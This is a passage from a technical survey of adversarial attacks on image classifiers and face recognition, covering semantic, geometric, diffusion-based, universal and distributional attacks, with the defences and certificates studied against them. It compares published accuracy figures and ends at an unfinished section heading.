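Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, offer a precise definition. Write P(y | x) for the share of people who would give image x the label y, and f(x) for the model's label. Take an image x that the model labels correctly. An altered version x′ can count as an adversarial example only if

the y with the highest P(y | x′) = the y with the highest P(y | x), and f(x′) ≠ that y

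They also require the altered images to look real. People rate images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and the average rating for altered images must be within 0.2 of the average for originals. This requirement suits an attacker who has to avoid suspicion, but it is stricter than preserving meaning, and many attackers don't need to meet it. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match may keep watching even if they notice the odd colours.

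People can't check whether an image has kept its meaning at each of an attack's several hundred steps, so researchers use substitutes for human judgment. The simplest is a limit on the norm of the change, but this rules out many harmless changes, such as shifting the whole picture sideways by a pixel.

A learned perceptual distance does better. LPIPS, the best known, passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal signals:

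d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of signals from all the layers, rescaled so that no layer dominates. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compared this distance with human judgement for seven attacks at three strengths each. People saw two pictures for a second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the pictures were the same. The average distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

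That result concerns averages over many pictures, and single pictures are much harder to judge. Fazlija's group tested fifteen automatic measures that compare an altered image with its original, and even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings of individual images. A perceptual distance also measures how different two pictures look, not whether they show the same thing. A short pen stroke can turn a 3 into an 8 while barely changing the picture, and repainting the wall behind a sofa can change much of the picture without changing what the object is.

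An image-text similarity score comes closer to measuring meaning. For example, a researcher can require the altered image's CLIP embedding to stay close to that of the text "a photo of a sofa". But attackers can fool CLIP too, so a search that rewards a high score may find images that fool both CLIP and the target classifier.

Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate whether images from six semantic attacks looked altered. All six attacks failed the realism test, with gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points against a tolerance of 0.2. The raters didn't judge what the images showed, so the study didn't test whether the images still matched their original labels.

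The automatic judges did not reproduce these human ratings. The attack that people found easiest to spot ranked first when eight measures of image quality were combined. GPT-4o rated the same kinds of image for a few dollars instead of about £215 per attack. It flagged 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks, but only 61% and 29% of those from the other two.

### A white heron and an almost black picture

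Preserved meaning is hard to define when colour helps distinguish two classes. ImageNet has separate classes for the little blue heron, whose adults are slate blue, and the great egret, which is white. If an attacker turns a heron white and the classifier answers "egret", the classifier may have made a mistake, or the attack may have changed the image's meaning.

Recolouring a little blue heron white exceeds a norm limit because thousands of colour values change by a large amount. A perceptual distance would be much the same as for a repainted car, since it doesn't account for colour mattering more in herons. An image-text score depends on the caption, because "a photo of a bird" still fits but "a photo of a little blue heron" may not. Most people would probably say "egret", as the classifier does, which would make this an invalid adversarial image and the classifier's answer a reasonable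 one. But young little blue herons are white, so an ornithologist who looked at the bill might keep the original label. Whether the image is valid therefore depends on who labels it and how specific the labels are.

Some colour attacks recolour only regions that could plausibly be many colours, such as a wall, and leave skin and sky alone.

Pictures that mean nothing to people can also fool classifiers. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) starts with a completely black picture and a target class. Its program repeatedly picks a pixel and one of its three colours at random, gives that colour a random value, and keeps the change only if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises, so it needs no gradients. A person sees the result as scattered dots on a black background. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 98.0% for a ResNet-50,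 with about 1.3% of the pixels changed, and 99.6% for a vision transformer, with 3.6% changed.

These pictures are not adversarial examples under the definition above, because they have no original label to preserve and people would not agree on a new one. The right answer is "none of these", which an ordinary ImageNet classifier can't give. Its class probabilities must add up to 100%, but it could spread them across many classes instead of putting nearly all of the probability on "chainlink fence". Only an attacker who is free to submit any image, such as a thief trying to unlock a phone, could use a picture like this.

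Gupta and colleagues then added a class for such pictures and retrained only the last layer of the classifiers. With up to 150,000 tries, the attack again reached a median confidence of 99.7% on the ResNet-50. Retraining more layers might help more. They also did not test any adversarially trained models.

### What each kind of attack searches over

A pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image searches over its 3,072 color values, while a semantic attack usually searches over other variables, chosen so that most of the images it can produce keep their meaning.

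An attacker can rotate and shift a picture by choosing just an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per picture, which is few enough for an attacker to test them all without access to the model's weights. Following gradients worked poorly because the loss rises and falls many times as the picture turns. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy against an attack using 200 gradient steps, but only 20.1% against the most damaging of ten random tries.

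Smooth warping, introduced by Chaowei Xiao's group in 2018, gives every pixel its own small displacement. A penalty makes neighbouring pixels move together, so the picture bends like a reflection in slightly uneven glass. The attacker uses gradients to find displacements that fool the classifier, which means adjusting thousands of numbers.

SemanticAdv, one of the six colour attacks that Fazlija's group tested, simply shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image but keeps its brightness. The more elaborate Natural Color Fool divides the image into regions and recolours each with colours that the same kind of object has in real photographs.

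Viewpoint attacks move the object or the camera. In 2018, Michael Alcorn's group used three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects to search for positions and angles from which a classifier no longer recognised them. A school bus lying on its side is still a school bus, but training photographs rarely show one. Rotating a flat photograph cannot produce this change, because turning a real object reveals surfaces that the photograph did not show.

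Laidlaw and colleagues don't specify the type of change. Their attack searches over all pixels for the image x′ that maximises

loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where d is the LPIPS distance and ε is now a limit on that distance. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. The attacker adjusts λ until the best image found stays within the limit. Such an image may combine slight warps, colour shifts and changes of texture. These attacks aim to be hard to notice, so they differ from the usual pixel attack mainly in how they measure the change.

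A generative model turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. An attacker can search over these codes instead of over pixels. Small changes to the code can alter a face's age or expression, which would take many coordinated changes to the pixels. In 2018 Yang Song's group used this approach in an attack that did not start from a given picture. They set a generator to produce pictures of a particular class, then searched for codes whose pictures a classifier mislabelled.

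Diffusion models have since taken over this role. DiffAttack, which shares its name with an unrelated attack on purification defences, converts a photograph into the code a diffusion model uses to represent it, then alters that code. It preserves the layout by keeping the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another, close to the originals. ACA also starts from a photograph's code, but moves along the set of codes that yield realistic pictures. AdvDiff instead generates a new picture, steering the denoising to produce an image of one class that the classifier labels as another. NatADiff steers the denoising towards the border between the two classes, so the picture may contain elements of the wrong class, which makes people more likely to change their answer too.

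Attacks that use realistic image generators can still produce unconvincing images. Fazlija's group found that DiffAttack often left unnaturally smooth textures or damaged written text. ACA tended to produce a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original.

### How a small rotation leaves the budget

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 steps in either direction on a 255-step scale. The images within this budget form a cube centred on the original, and training against ℓ∞ attacks covers that cube. Even a small rotation changes some values by more than 8 steps, which puts the rotated image outside the cube.

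If the left half of a 32 by 32 picture is dark grey (value 40) and the right half is light grey (value 200), moving the picture one pixel to the left turns a column of 32 dark pixels light. Ignoring the picture's border, 96 colour values each change by 160 steps, which is 20 times the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ2 length of the change is about 6.1, more than 12 times the usual limit of 0.5.

Rotating the picture about its centre by a small angle θ, in radians, moves the top of the dividing line sideways by 15 × θ pixels, because the top is about 15 pixels from the centre. When θ is 1/300, or about 0.19 degrees, the edge there moves by a twentieth of a pixel, and blending changes the nearest values by about a twentieth of 160, or 8 steps. Any larger rotation falls outside the cube, and the attack of Engstrom and colleagues can rotate a picture more than 150 times as far.

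Photographs have softer edges than this example, so their curves stay inside the cube for slightly larger rotations. But an easily visible rotation would still take almost any photograph well outside it.

### How models trained on pixel attacks fare

Engstrom's group tested a CIFAR-10 network after ℓ∞ adversarial training. Its accuracy fell from 80.21% on unaltered pictures to 6.02% when the attacker chose the worst of the 775 combinations, and to 19.38% when the attacker chose the worst of ten random ones. An ordinary network fell from 92.62% to 2.80% when the attacker could choose from all 775, so adversarial training had given very little protection. On handwritten digits, it even seemed to do harm, since the adversarially trained network kept 1.20% accuracy and the ordinary one kept 26.02%.

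Rotating and shifting pictures still reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 6.55% when the group trained and tested it on pictures with a wide black border. The border kept the pictures' corners from being cut off, so lost image content does not explain the errors.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared warping, recolouring and perceptual attacks with pixel attacks on the same networks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last two rows show defences that train networks against a wider range of changes.

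| Trained against | Unaltered pictures | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | Smooth warping | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Smooth warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 1.1% |
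| Perceptual attacks | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 9.8% |

Against the network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the pixel attack succeeded on 43.5% of the images the network otherwise classified correctly, and warping succeeded on 94.5%. Recolouring did slightly worse than the pixel attack, at 37.2%. This recolouring attack limits how far each colour can move, and many of its changes probably resemble the pixel changes the network was trained to resist.

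The attacks in the table may differ in how visible they are. To control for this, Laidlaw's group set limits on the attacks so that people noticed each about equally often, using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Against a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, the pixel attack then succeeded on 31.8% of images, recolouring on 54.1%, warping on 94.4% and the perceptual attack on all of them.

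This strongly supports premise 3, that attackers can gain by dropping the budget. It also narrows the claim about imperceptible changes to those that are small in a particular norm, because at equal visibility the networks resisted the changes they had trained on far better than changes of another shape.

Both sets of networks are old, and today's best models withstand far more pixel attacks. They might also resist warps and rotations better, but there is no geometric reason to expect this, because they are still trained only on images within a cube or ball around each original in pixel space.

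Giving an attack more freedom to change an image doesn't always make it succeed more often. Fazlija's group ran its six attacks on a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The model classified all 2,966 original pictures correctly. The last column gives the difference in average realism between original and altered pictures, on the scale from −2 to +2.

| Attack | What it changes | Success rate | Realism gap |
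|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation of the whole picture | 14.2% | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colours, through a colouring network | 30.8% | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours of separate regions | 92.2% | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion code, with the layout held steady | 45.2% | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Picture drawn by a generative model that stays near the original | 8.1% | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion code, along realistic pictures | 42.8% | 1.87 |

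In these six cases, the more successful attacks tended to be easier to spot, although Fazlija and colleagues see no correlation between an attack's success and how well it escapes notice. Natural Color Fool succeeded almost every time and also produced the most obvious fakes. The attacks may have needed larger changes to fool the robust model, since the examples in the original papers look less conspicuous.

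### Why resistance to one change need not carry over

The half-dark, half-light picture also shows why resistance to one kind of change may not help with another. Suppose a classifier averages the pixels in a fixed column just left of the dividing line and labels the picture "dark" if the result is below 100. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise the average only from 40 to 48, which leaves the label unchanged. Moving the picture one pixel to the left raises the average to 200 and changes the label.

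A second classifier averages all the pixels in the picture and labels it "dark" if the average is below 125. The average here is 120. Shifting the picture can't change the average if pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, but the ℓ∞ attacker can raise it to 128. This classifier therefore withstands shifts but not the ℓ∞ attack, the reverse of the first classifier.

Training on one kind of change pushes a network to ignore that change, but the network can still rely on anything else that predicts the label. In Laidlaw's table, training against warps gave 53.9% accuracy under warping but 0.1% under the pixel attack, and training against recolouring gave no protection from warps. Engstrom's group also found that rotating a picture and then adding an ℓ∞ perturbation lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the two separate effects.

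A defender can train a network on several kinds of change at once, but this can weaken its resistance to any one of them. The network trained on the worst of four attacks had 25.7% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, about half that of the network trained on that attack alone. It also had almost no resistance to the perceptual attack, which was not among the four.

### Training against wider changes

Training works fairly well against rotations and shifts. Engstrom's group tried ten random combinations of the two on each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training take about six times as long. This raised worst-case accuracy from 3% to about 70% on CIFAR-10, and from 31% to just over 50% on ImageNet. Adding a majority vote over randomly rotated and shifted copies of the test picture raised accuracy further, to 82% and 56%.

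Laidlaw and colleagues wanted protection against changes that the defender had not foreseen. Their perceptual adversarial training keeps the usual min-max objective but measures the size of a change by LPIPS distance instead of a norm. They tested a network trained this way on ImageNet-100 against five attacks absent from its training: ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping, recolouring and changes to a picture's JPEG components. It classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under every one of the five, compared with 0.5% for a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks and 12.3% for one trained on ℓ2 attacks.

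This defence reduced clean accuracy to 72.6%, compared with 81.7% for the ℓ∞ network. The full-strength perceptual attack still reduced the defended network's accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 2.4%.

Larger edits call for training in a generator's code. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, did this for face recognition. Their attack converts a photograph into the code l of a face generator and looks for a change δ that minimises

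similarity( F(G(l + δ)), F(xₑ) ), with ‖δ‖₂ no larger than β

F is the recognition network's embedding, and xₑ is another photograph of the same person, already on file. Common edits made the face older or younger, turned the head or changed the lighting. The StyleAT defence trains the network on quick, three-step versions of these edits with small pixel perturbations added.

Shapira's group also asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that people and a ResNet accepted as matches. The network results come from one collection of photographs, while the human results combine that collection with a second one.

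| Limit on the edit, β | People | Undefended network | Network with StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | about 85% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| 1.5 | 57.3% | 83.8% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 70.8% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 39.5% | 50.7% |

StyleAT helped at every limit and did not reduce accuracy on unedited faces. On the second collection, it helped slightly more at limits of 1 and 1.5 but less at 2, and its gain at the largest limit was less than one percentage point.

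The human results make the attack's success harder to interpret. People said the edited face belonged to someone else in about half of their answers at a limit of 2, and in two-thirds at a limit of 3. A network that gives the same answer is not obviously wrong, and an official might also turn away someone whose passport photo had been edited this heavily. People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces even without edits, so these figures don't establish how many of the edits preserved identity. But at the larger limits, the attack's successes clearly include many cases in which people also saw a different person.

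The same study found that an attack can look semantic and still rely partly on fine noise. DiffPrivate, a rival attack that edits faces with a diffusion model, lost much of its effect when the defender applied JPEG compression or similar filters. Including pixel perturbations in training raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, but changed accuracy against the study's own attack by only about one point in either direction.

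### Votes, detectors and certificates

Other defenders leave the classifier unchanged and alter the images it receives. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radio echoes. A vehicle's radar image depends strongly on the viewing angle. The defence uses a generative model to turn a possibly attacked image into views of the same vehicle from ten random angles, then takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for those views.

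In tests on 500 images of ten kinds of vehicle, the strongest PGD attack cut accuracy from 90.0% to zero without the defence, but accuracy was 94.2% with it. Under an attack that added three false but physically plausible reflections, accuracy was 30.5% without the defence and 85.6% with it.

The attacker in these tests fooled the classifier but did not take the generator into account, and Brignac and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Purification defences, which also pass an attacked image through a generative model, scored well until researchers attacked the whole system, so this defence should be tested the same way. The vote also has no certificate of robustness. The proof for ordinary smoothing relies on noise whose distribution the defender knows exactly, whereas here the attacked image influences every view the generator draws.

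A detector tries to reject altered pictures instead of labelling them correctly. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) combines a network that recognises types of attack with checks on whether flipping, blurring or compressing a picture changes a classifier's answer. In tests on clean pictures and five types of attack, including geometric ones, the detector was 90.7% accurate. The network learns from labelled examples of the same five types, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detector handles new ones, and the paper lists adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

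Defenders can certify classifiers against some geometric changes. For example, a defender can make many copies of a picture, shift each sideways by a random number of pixels, and take a vote on the label. The shifts are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 and rounded to whole pixels. If the picture wraps round at its edges, an attacker's shift adds to the defender's, so the smoothing formula applies with pixels of shift in place of ℓ2 distance. If 90% of the copies get the same label, the certified radius is 5 × 1.28, or 6.4 pixels, so no sideways shift of up to 6 whole pixels can change the vote.

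Rotation is harder to certify because rotating an image blends neighbouring pixels. Rotating it by 10 degrees and then by 5 therefore doesn't give exactly the same result as rotating it by 15, so the proof must also bound the difference.

For edits made with a generator, Shapira and colleagues suggest applying randomised smoothing to the latent code. The certificate would cover every edit within some distance of the original code. It would not show that people still see the same face at that distance, so someone would have to ask people in order to choose the radius.

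## Attacks on a concept or a data distribution instead of one image

Most semantic attacks start from a given image, but other attacks target many images at once or generate new ones. Researchers describe several of these as attacks on a distribution, although they have little in common. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that an attacker adds to any image. A distributional adversary may alter every image in a collection, limited only in the average size of the changes. A concept-based attack generates a new picture of a chosen object.

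At the same budget, no universal perturbation can fool more images than the best perturbations tailored to each image. An attacker who only has to keep the average perturbation size within that budget can fool at least as many images as one who must keep every perturbation within it. Concept-based attacks have no pixel budget, so they can't be compared this way.

### One pattern for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v such that

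‖v‖ ≤ ε, and f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most natural images x

Their program starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding the pattern doesn't change an image's label, the program finds the smallest further change that would, adds it to the pattern, and then reduces the pattern as needed to stay within the budget. It makes several passes through the images, until the pattern changes enough of their labels.

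The group computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each colour value by at most 10 steps, and tested them on 50,000 other photographs. On six undefended networks, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the new photographs. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The pattern computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks. These results fit the linear account of adversarial examples.

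*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) treats universality as an extra constraint on the attacker, since the same perturbation has to work on every input. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) loosened the constraint by using a separate perturbation for each class. They computed the perturbations directly from a network's weights, without training images, and fooled ImageNet networks 34% to 51% of the time.

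Once an attacker has computed a universal perturbation, they can add it to new images without further computation or access to the model. But it poses no additional threat to a robust classifier, because an attacker who perturbs each image separately, under the same size limit, could already have chosen that pattern. Training on a fixed set of universal perturbations is a poor defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned one network on images altered with ten of them, then computed a new perturbation against the fine-tuned network. The fooling rate fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

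### A budget shared across the data

Suppose four images need changes of 2, 4, 10 and 20 steps before a classifier mislabels them. An attacker who may change each image by up to 4 steps can fool the classifier on two of them. If the limit is instead an average of 4 steps per image, the attacker has 16 steps to divide among the images and can fool the classifier on three by leaving the hardest image unchanged, since 2 + 4 + 10 = 16.

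The general rule for a distributional adversary is

average over images of d(x, x′)ᵖ ≤ εᵖ

where d is the distance between an image and its altered version, for example in the ℓ∞ norm. With p = 1 the rule limits the average movement. With p = 2 it limits the root mean square, which makes large movements more expensive. As p grows towards infinity, the rule becomes the usual limit on each image. Mathematicians call the corresponding distance between two collections of data the Wasserstein distance.

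With p = 2 and ε = 4, the squares of the four movements can add up to at most 64. Flipping the two easiest images uses 4 + 16 = 20, which leaves 44, and flipping the third would take 100. However, under the theory, an attacker can alter an image in only some of its appearances, so the remaining 44 is enough to flip the third image 44% of the time.

In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017), Staib and Jegelka proved that a distributional adversary, which must keep the average change across images within ε, is at least as strong as one that must keep the change to every image within ε. Any attack that meets the per-image limit also meets the average limit, so the distributional adversary could always choose it.

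For several years researchers used this adversary to motivate training methods but tested the resulting models with ordinary attacks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, developed what they believe was the first attack that uses the shared budget. In each step, an image moves by an amount proportional to

(size of its gradient)^(q − 1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

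For p = 2, q is also 2, so an image whose loss rises twice as steeply moves twice as far. When p is infinite, q is 1 and the exponent is zero, so every image moves equally far, and under an ℓ∞ norm the method becomes PGD. Bai and colleagues also changed the loss so that an image's gradient vanishes once the classifier mislabels it, because moving it further would waste the budget.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) solved the problem more directly in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, using two stages. For each image, their program moves towards a few likely wrong labels in steps of a quarter of the budget. When the label changes, it repeatedly halves the gap between the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one to find a nearby error. After doing this for every image, it allocates the shared budget where it produces the most errors, as in the example with four images.

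The table lists three robust ResNet-18 networks and the lowest accuracy of each under the attacks compared. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Limit on each image | Limit on the root mean square | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
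| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, setting the perturbation budget as an average across images raised the attack's success rate from 34% to 85%. Across ten CIFAR-10 models, the new search reduced average accuracy to 29.52% with p = 2 and 17.97% with p = 1.

These large drops don't show that robust models are weak against imperceptible changes. The search could change a CIFAR-10 image by up to 32 steps, four times the nominal budget. With an average limit of 8 steps, the attack flipped about 72% of the test images, so it could use an average of about 11 steps on each image it flipped. Many changes must therefore have exceeded the range covered in adversarial training, and some were probably easy to see. Le and colleagues didn't ask people to label the changed images, although even changes of 8 steps can affect what people see.

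No real attacker has to obey an average limit either. Such a limit might suit someone who uploads thousands of pictures and needs as many as possible to get through while changing only a few conspicuously. Staib and Jegelka studied it for another reason: training images are only a sample of the images a model will process. If the whole population lies within a distance ε₁ of the sample, a model that withstands attacks with a shared budget of ε₁ + ε₂ on the sample also withstands attacks with a budget of ε₂ on the population.

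In their own tests on handwritten digits, the network trained on an ordinary multi-step attack resisted that attack better than any other, including the one trained against the stronger adversary. They suggest that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution, or that training against the stronger adversary may have reduced resistance to ordinary attacks while increasing resistance to that adversary.

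### Guarantees against a shared budget

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found a way to bound the damage. They replace the limit with a price γ that the attacker pays for each unit of movement. For each image x, the attacker's best net gain is

φ(x) = max over x′ of [ loss(x′) − γ · cost(x, x′) ]

For every attack with an average cost of at most ρ, and every price γ,

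average loss ≤ γρ + average of φ

This is because the average loss equals the attack's average net gain plus γ times the average cost. The average net gain can't exceed the average of φ, and the average cost can't exceed ρ.

The four images show how tight this bound can be. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each step subtracts 0.1, flipping the image at distance 2 gives a net gain of 0.8, the one at distance 4 gives 0.6, and the one at distance 10 gives 0. Flipping the image at distance 20 would give a negative result, so it is left alone and adds 0. The average of φ is therefore 1.4/4 = 0.35, and γρ is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The bound is their sum, 0.75, so no attack with an average budget of 4 can flip more than three of the four images.

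For a neural network, computing φ requires finding the worst altered image, which is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units. Sinha and colleagues instead use smooth units and a large penalty on changes to the image. The penalty then curves more sharply than the loss can, so the attacker's problem has a single peak, which simple gradient steps find. But a large penalty corresponds to a small attack budget. For larger budgets, there may be more than one peak, and the training method becomes a heuristic with no guarantee.

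They tested the method on MNIST digits, where all the trained networks had at least 99% accuracy on clean images. The single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. Their network matched or beat other adversarially trained networks against small perturbations but did worse against large ones. They also proved a version of the bound for images outside the sample, which adds an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. They warn that this version may be too loose for security-critical applications.

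The bound also limits the average loss rather than the number of errors. With cross-entropy, every misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so a guaranteed average loss of 0.1 allows errors on at most 14% of images. But comparing two models by their loss can be misleading. A ten-class model that gives the right class a probability of 12% and every other class just under 10% is correct with a loss of 2.12, while a model that gives the right class 49% and one rival 51% is wrong with a loss of 0.71. Le and colleagues proved that a model with almost no correct answers under attack can have a lower worst-case loss than one that makes no errors at all.

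### Adversarial examples as samples

The concept-based attack comes from a different way of describing ordinary attacks. Szegedy's group searched for a small value of distance plus loss. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, turn that sum into a probability distribution, in which images with a smaller sum are more likely:

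p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

p_vic(x) ∝ exp(−c · loss(x, target)), and p_dis(x) ∝ exp(−D(x, original))

The victim distribution, p_vic, assigns higher probability to images that the classifier gives the target label. The distance distribution, p_dis, assigns higher probability to images close to the original. The attack multiplies the two, so it mostly draws images that are fairly likely under both. If D is the squared ℓ2 distance, p_dis is a normal distribution centred on the original image, and the attack resembles a conventional one.

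The attacker can also replace p_dis with a generative model fitted closely to the original image, as in the AdvPP attack that Fazlija's group tested. Such a model gives a high probability to a slightly turned head, even though thousands of pixels have changed, and a low probability to random noise.

*Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) fits the generative model to a set of pictures of the same thing and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. The concept can be a whole class, such as "corgi", or one particular corgi with long ears and a pale left cheek. Earlier attacks generated new members of a class, while this one aims to keep the identity of an individual. The attacked picture may show the dog in a new pose, from another side or in another place.

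Zhang and colleagues start from the view that small perturbations increasingly fail as defences improve, particularly when they have to transfer to other models. They explain this by the overlap between the two distributions. Following a robust classifier's gradients produces recognisable objects, so its victim distribution should consist largely of pictures with real features of the target class. Very few of these are close to a single photograph of a corgi, so the attack has to produce either pictures that no longer look like the original or pictures that don't fool the classifier. A distribution that covers many pictures of the dog is wider and should overlap more with the victim distribution.

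### Does a wider distribution come closer?

The paper supports this argument with a theorem about the KL divergence KL(p‖q), where p is the victim distribution and q is a distance distribution of the form exp(−βD). Under the theorem, widening q by reducing β lowers KL(p‖q) as long as samples from p are, on average, further from q's centre than samples from q are.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let p be a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and let q have mean 0 and standard deviation s. Then

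KL(p‖q) = ln s + 17/(2s²) − 1/2

The table also gives the divergence in the opposite direction and the centre of the product of the two distributions, where the attack would draw its samples.

| s | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Centre of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

When s is 1, the samples centre on 2, two standard deviations from the middle of both distributions, so they are poor examples of both the original and the target. When s is 4, they centre on 3.8, which is close to the middle of p and less than one standard deviation from the middle of q, so they suit both. KL(p‖q) stops falling when s reaches √17, or about 4.1, because the theorem's condition then fails. By s = 8, q spreads much of its probability over places where p has none.

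Zhang and colleagues argue that the condition always holds in their setting because a distance distribution must be concentrated around its concept. This is plausible when the concept is a single dog, but less so when it is very broad.

The experiment that should confirm the theorem measures KL(q‖p) instead. In the example, this divergence rises with s from the start, so a result in one direction doesn't establish the same result in the other. For each of 26 objects, the experiment compared a generator fitted to the whole concept with one fitted to a single picture. Averaged over 30 target classes, the divergence from the victim distribution was lower for the concept in all 26 cases. For some objects, the average difference was small compared with the variation. For a plush bear it was −467 ± 1,413, so the sign was probably reversed for some targets.

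Several of the differences are between −5,000 and −12,000, which is also hard to explain by the classifier alone. The attack multiplies the log-probability of the target class by 30. If the measurement used the same factor, a difference of −12,000 would require log-probabilities about 400 apart, which classifiers rarely produce. Most of the difference therefore probably reflects how narrowly each generator was fitted to its pictures rather than how easily those pictures fool the classifier.

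### 780 attempts on each network

The attack's success rates are more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues took 26 animals, toys and everyday objects from DreamBooth, which has a few photographs of each. To make 30 more pictures of each object, they trained an image generator to draw it and gave the generator varied prompts written by GPT-4o. They then fitted a diffusion model to each object's pictures.

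Each attack tried to make a ResNet-50 classifier assign each of 30 randomly chosen ImageNet labels, such as "airliner" or "pizza", to every object, for a total of 780 attempts. Five people judged whether the attacked image and the original showed the same object. The researchers later repeated the attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, without human raters.

| Attack | Success, undefended ResNet-50 | Judged the same item | Success, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
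|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 1.15% | 18.6% | 0.90% |
| ACA | 6.03% | 28.1% | 5.13% |
| DiffAttack | 84.23% | 75.8% | 81.79% |
| Single-image version | 59.23% | 80.4% | 61.28% |
| Concept-based, cautious choice | 97.82% | 96.5% | 94.23% |
| Concept-based, aggressive choice | 97.82% | 88.1% | 94.23% |

The concept-based attack and its single-image version each draw ten pictures and keep the one for which the classifier ranks the target label highest. When several pictures tie, the aggressive rule keeps the one with the highest classifier confidence in the target, while the cautious rule keeps the one with the lowest, which tends to look more like the original object.

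On the undefended network, the cautious version must have both fooled the classifier and kept the item recognisable in at least 94% of attempts, even if no attempt failed both tests. The figure is at most 76% for DiffAttack and at most 59% for the single-image version. The cautious version's advantage is too large to be due to sampling chance.

The concept-based attack leads DiffAttack partly because it gets ten tries. With one picture per attempt, it succeeded 81.41% of the time, slightly less often than DiffAttack. It still beat the single-image version, which succeeded only 26.03% of the time with one picture. If that version's tries had been independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded about 95% of the time. The actual rate was 59.23%, which suggests that some pairs of picture and target were nearly impossible from a single starting image, as expected from the overlap argument.

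The human ratings measure only identity. Raters were instructed to compare shape and colour and to accept extra or missing accessories. They were not asked whether the picture looked real or whether a suspicious viewer would notice something odd. The attacks ranked quite differently on an automatic similarity score based on CLIP. Natural Color Fool came first, although people accepted fewer than a fifth of its pictures, and the single-image version scored higher than the concept-based one.

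Some objects, such as a toy monster and a pile-of-poo emoji, have no obvious ImageNet class. The classifier would mislabel them even without an attack, so a wrong label would not show that an untargeted attack had worked. Requiring the attack to produce one particular wrong label avoids most of this problem.

### Tests on defended models

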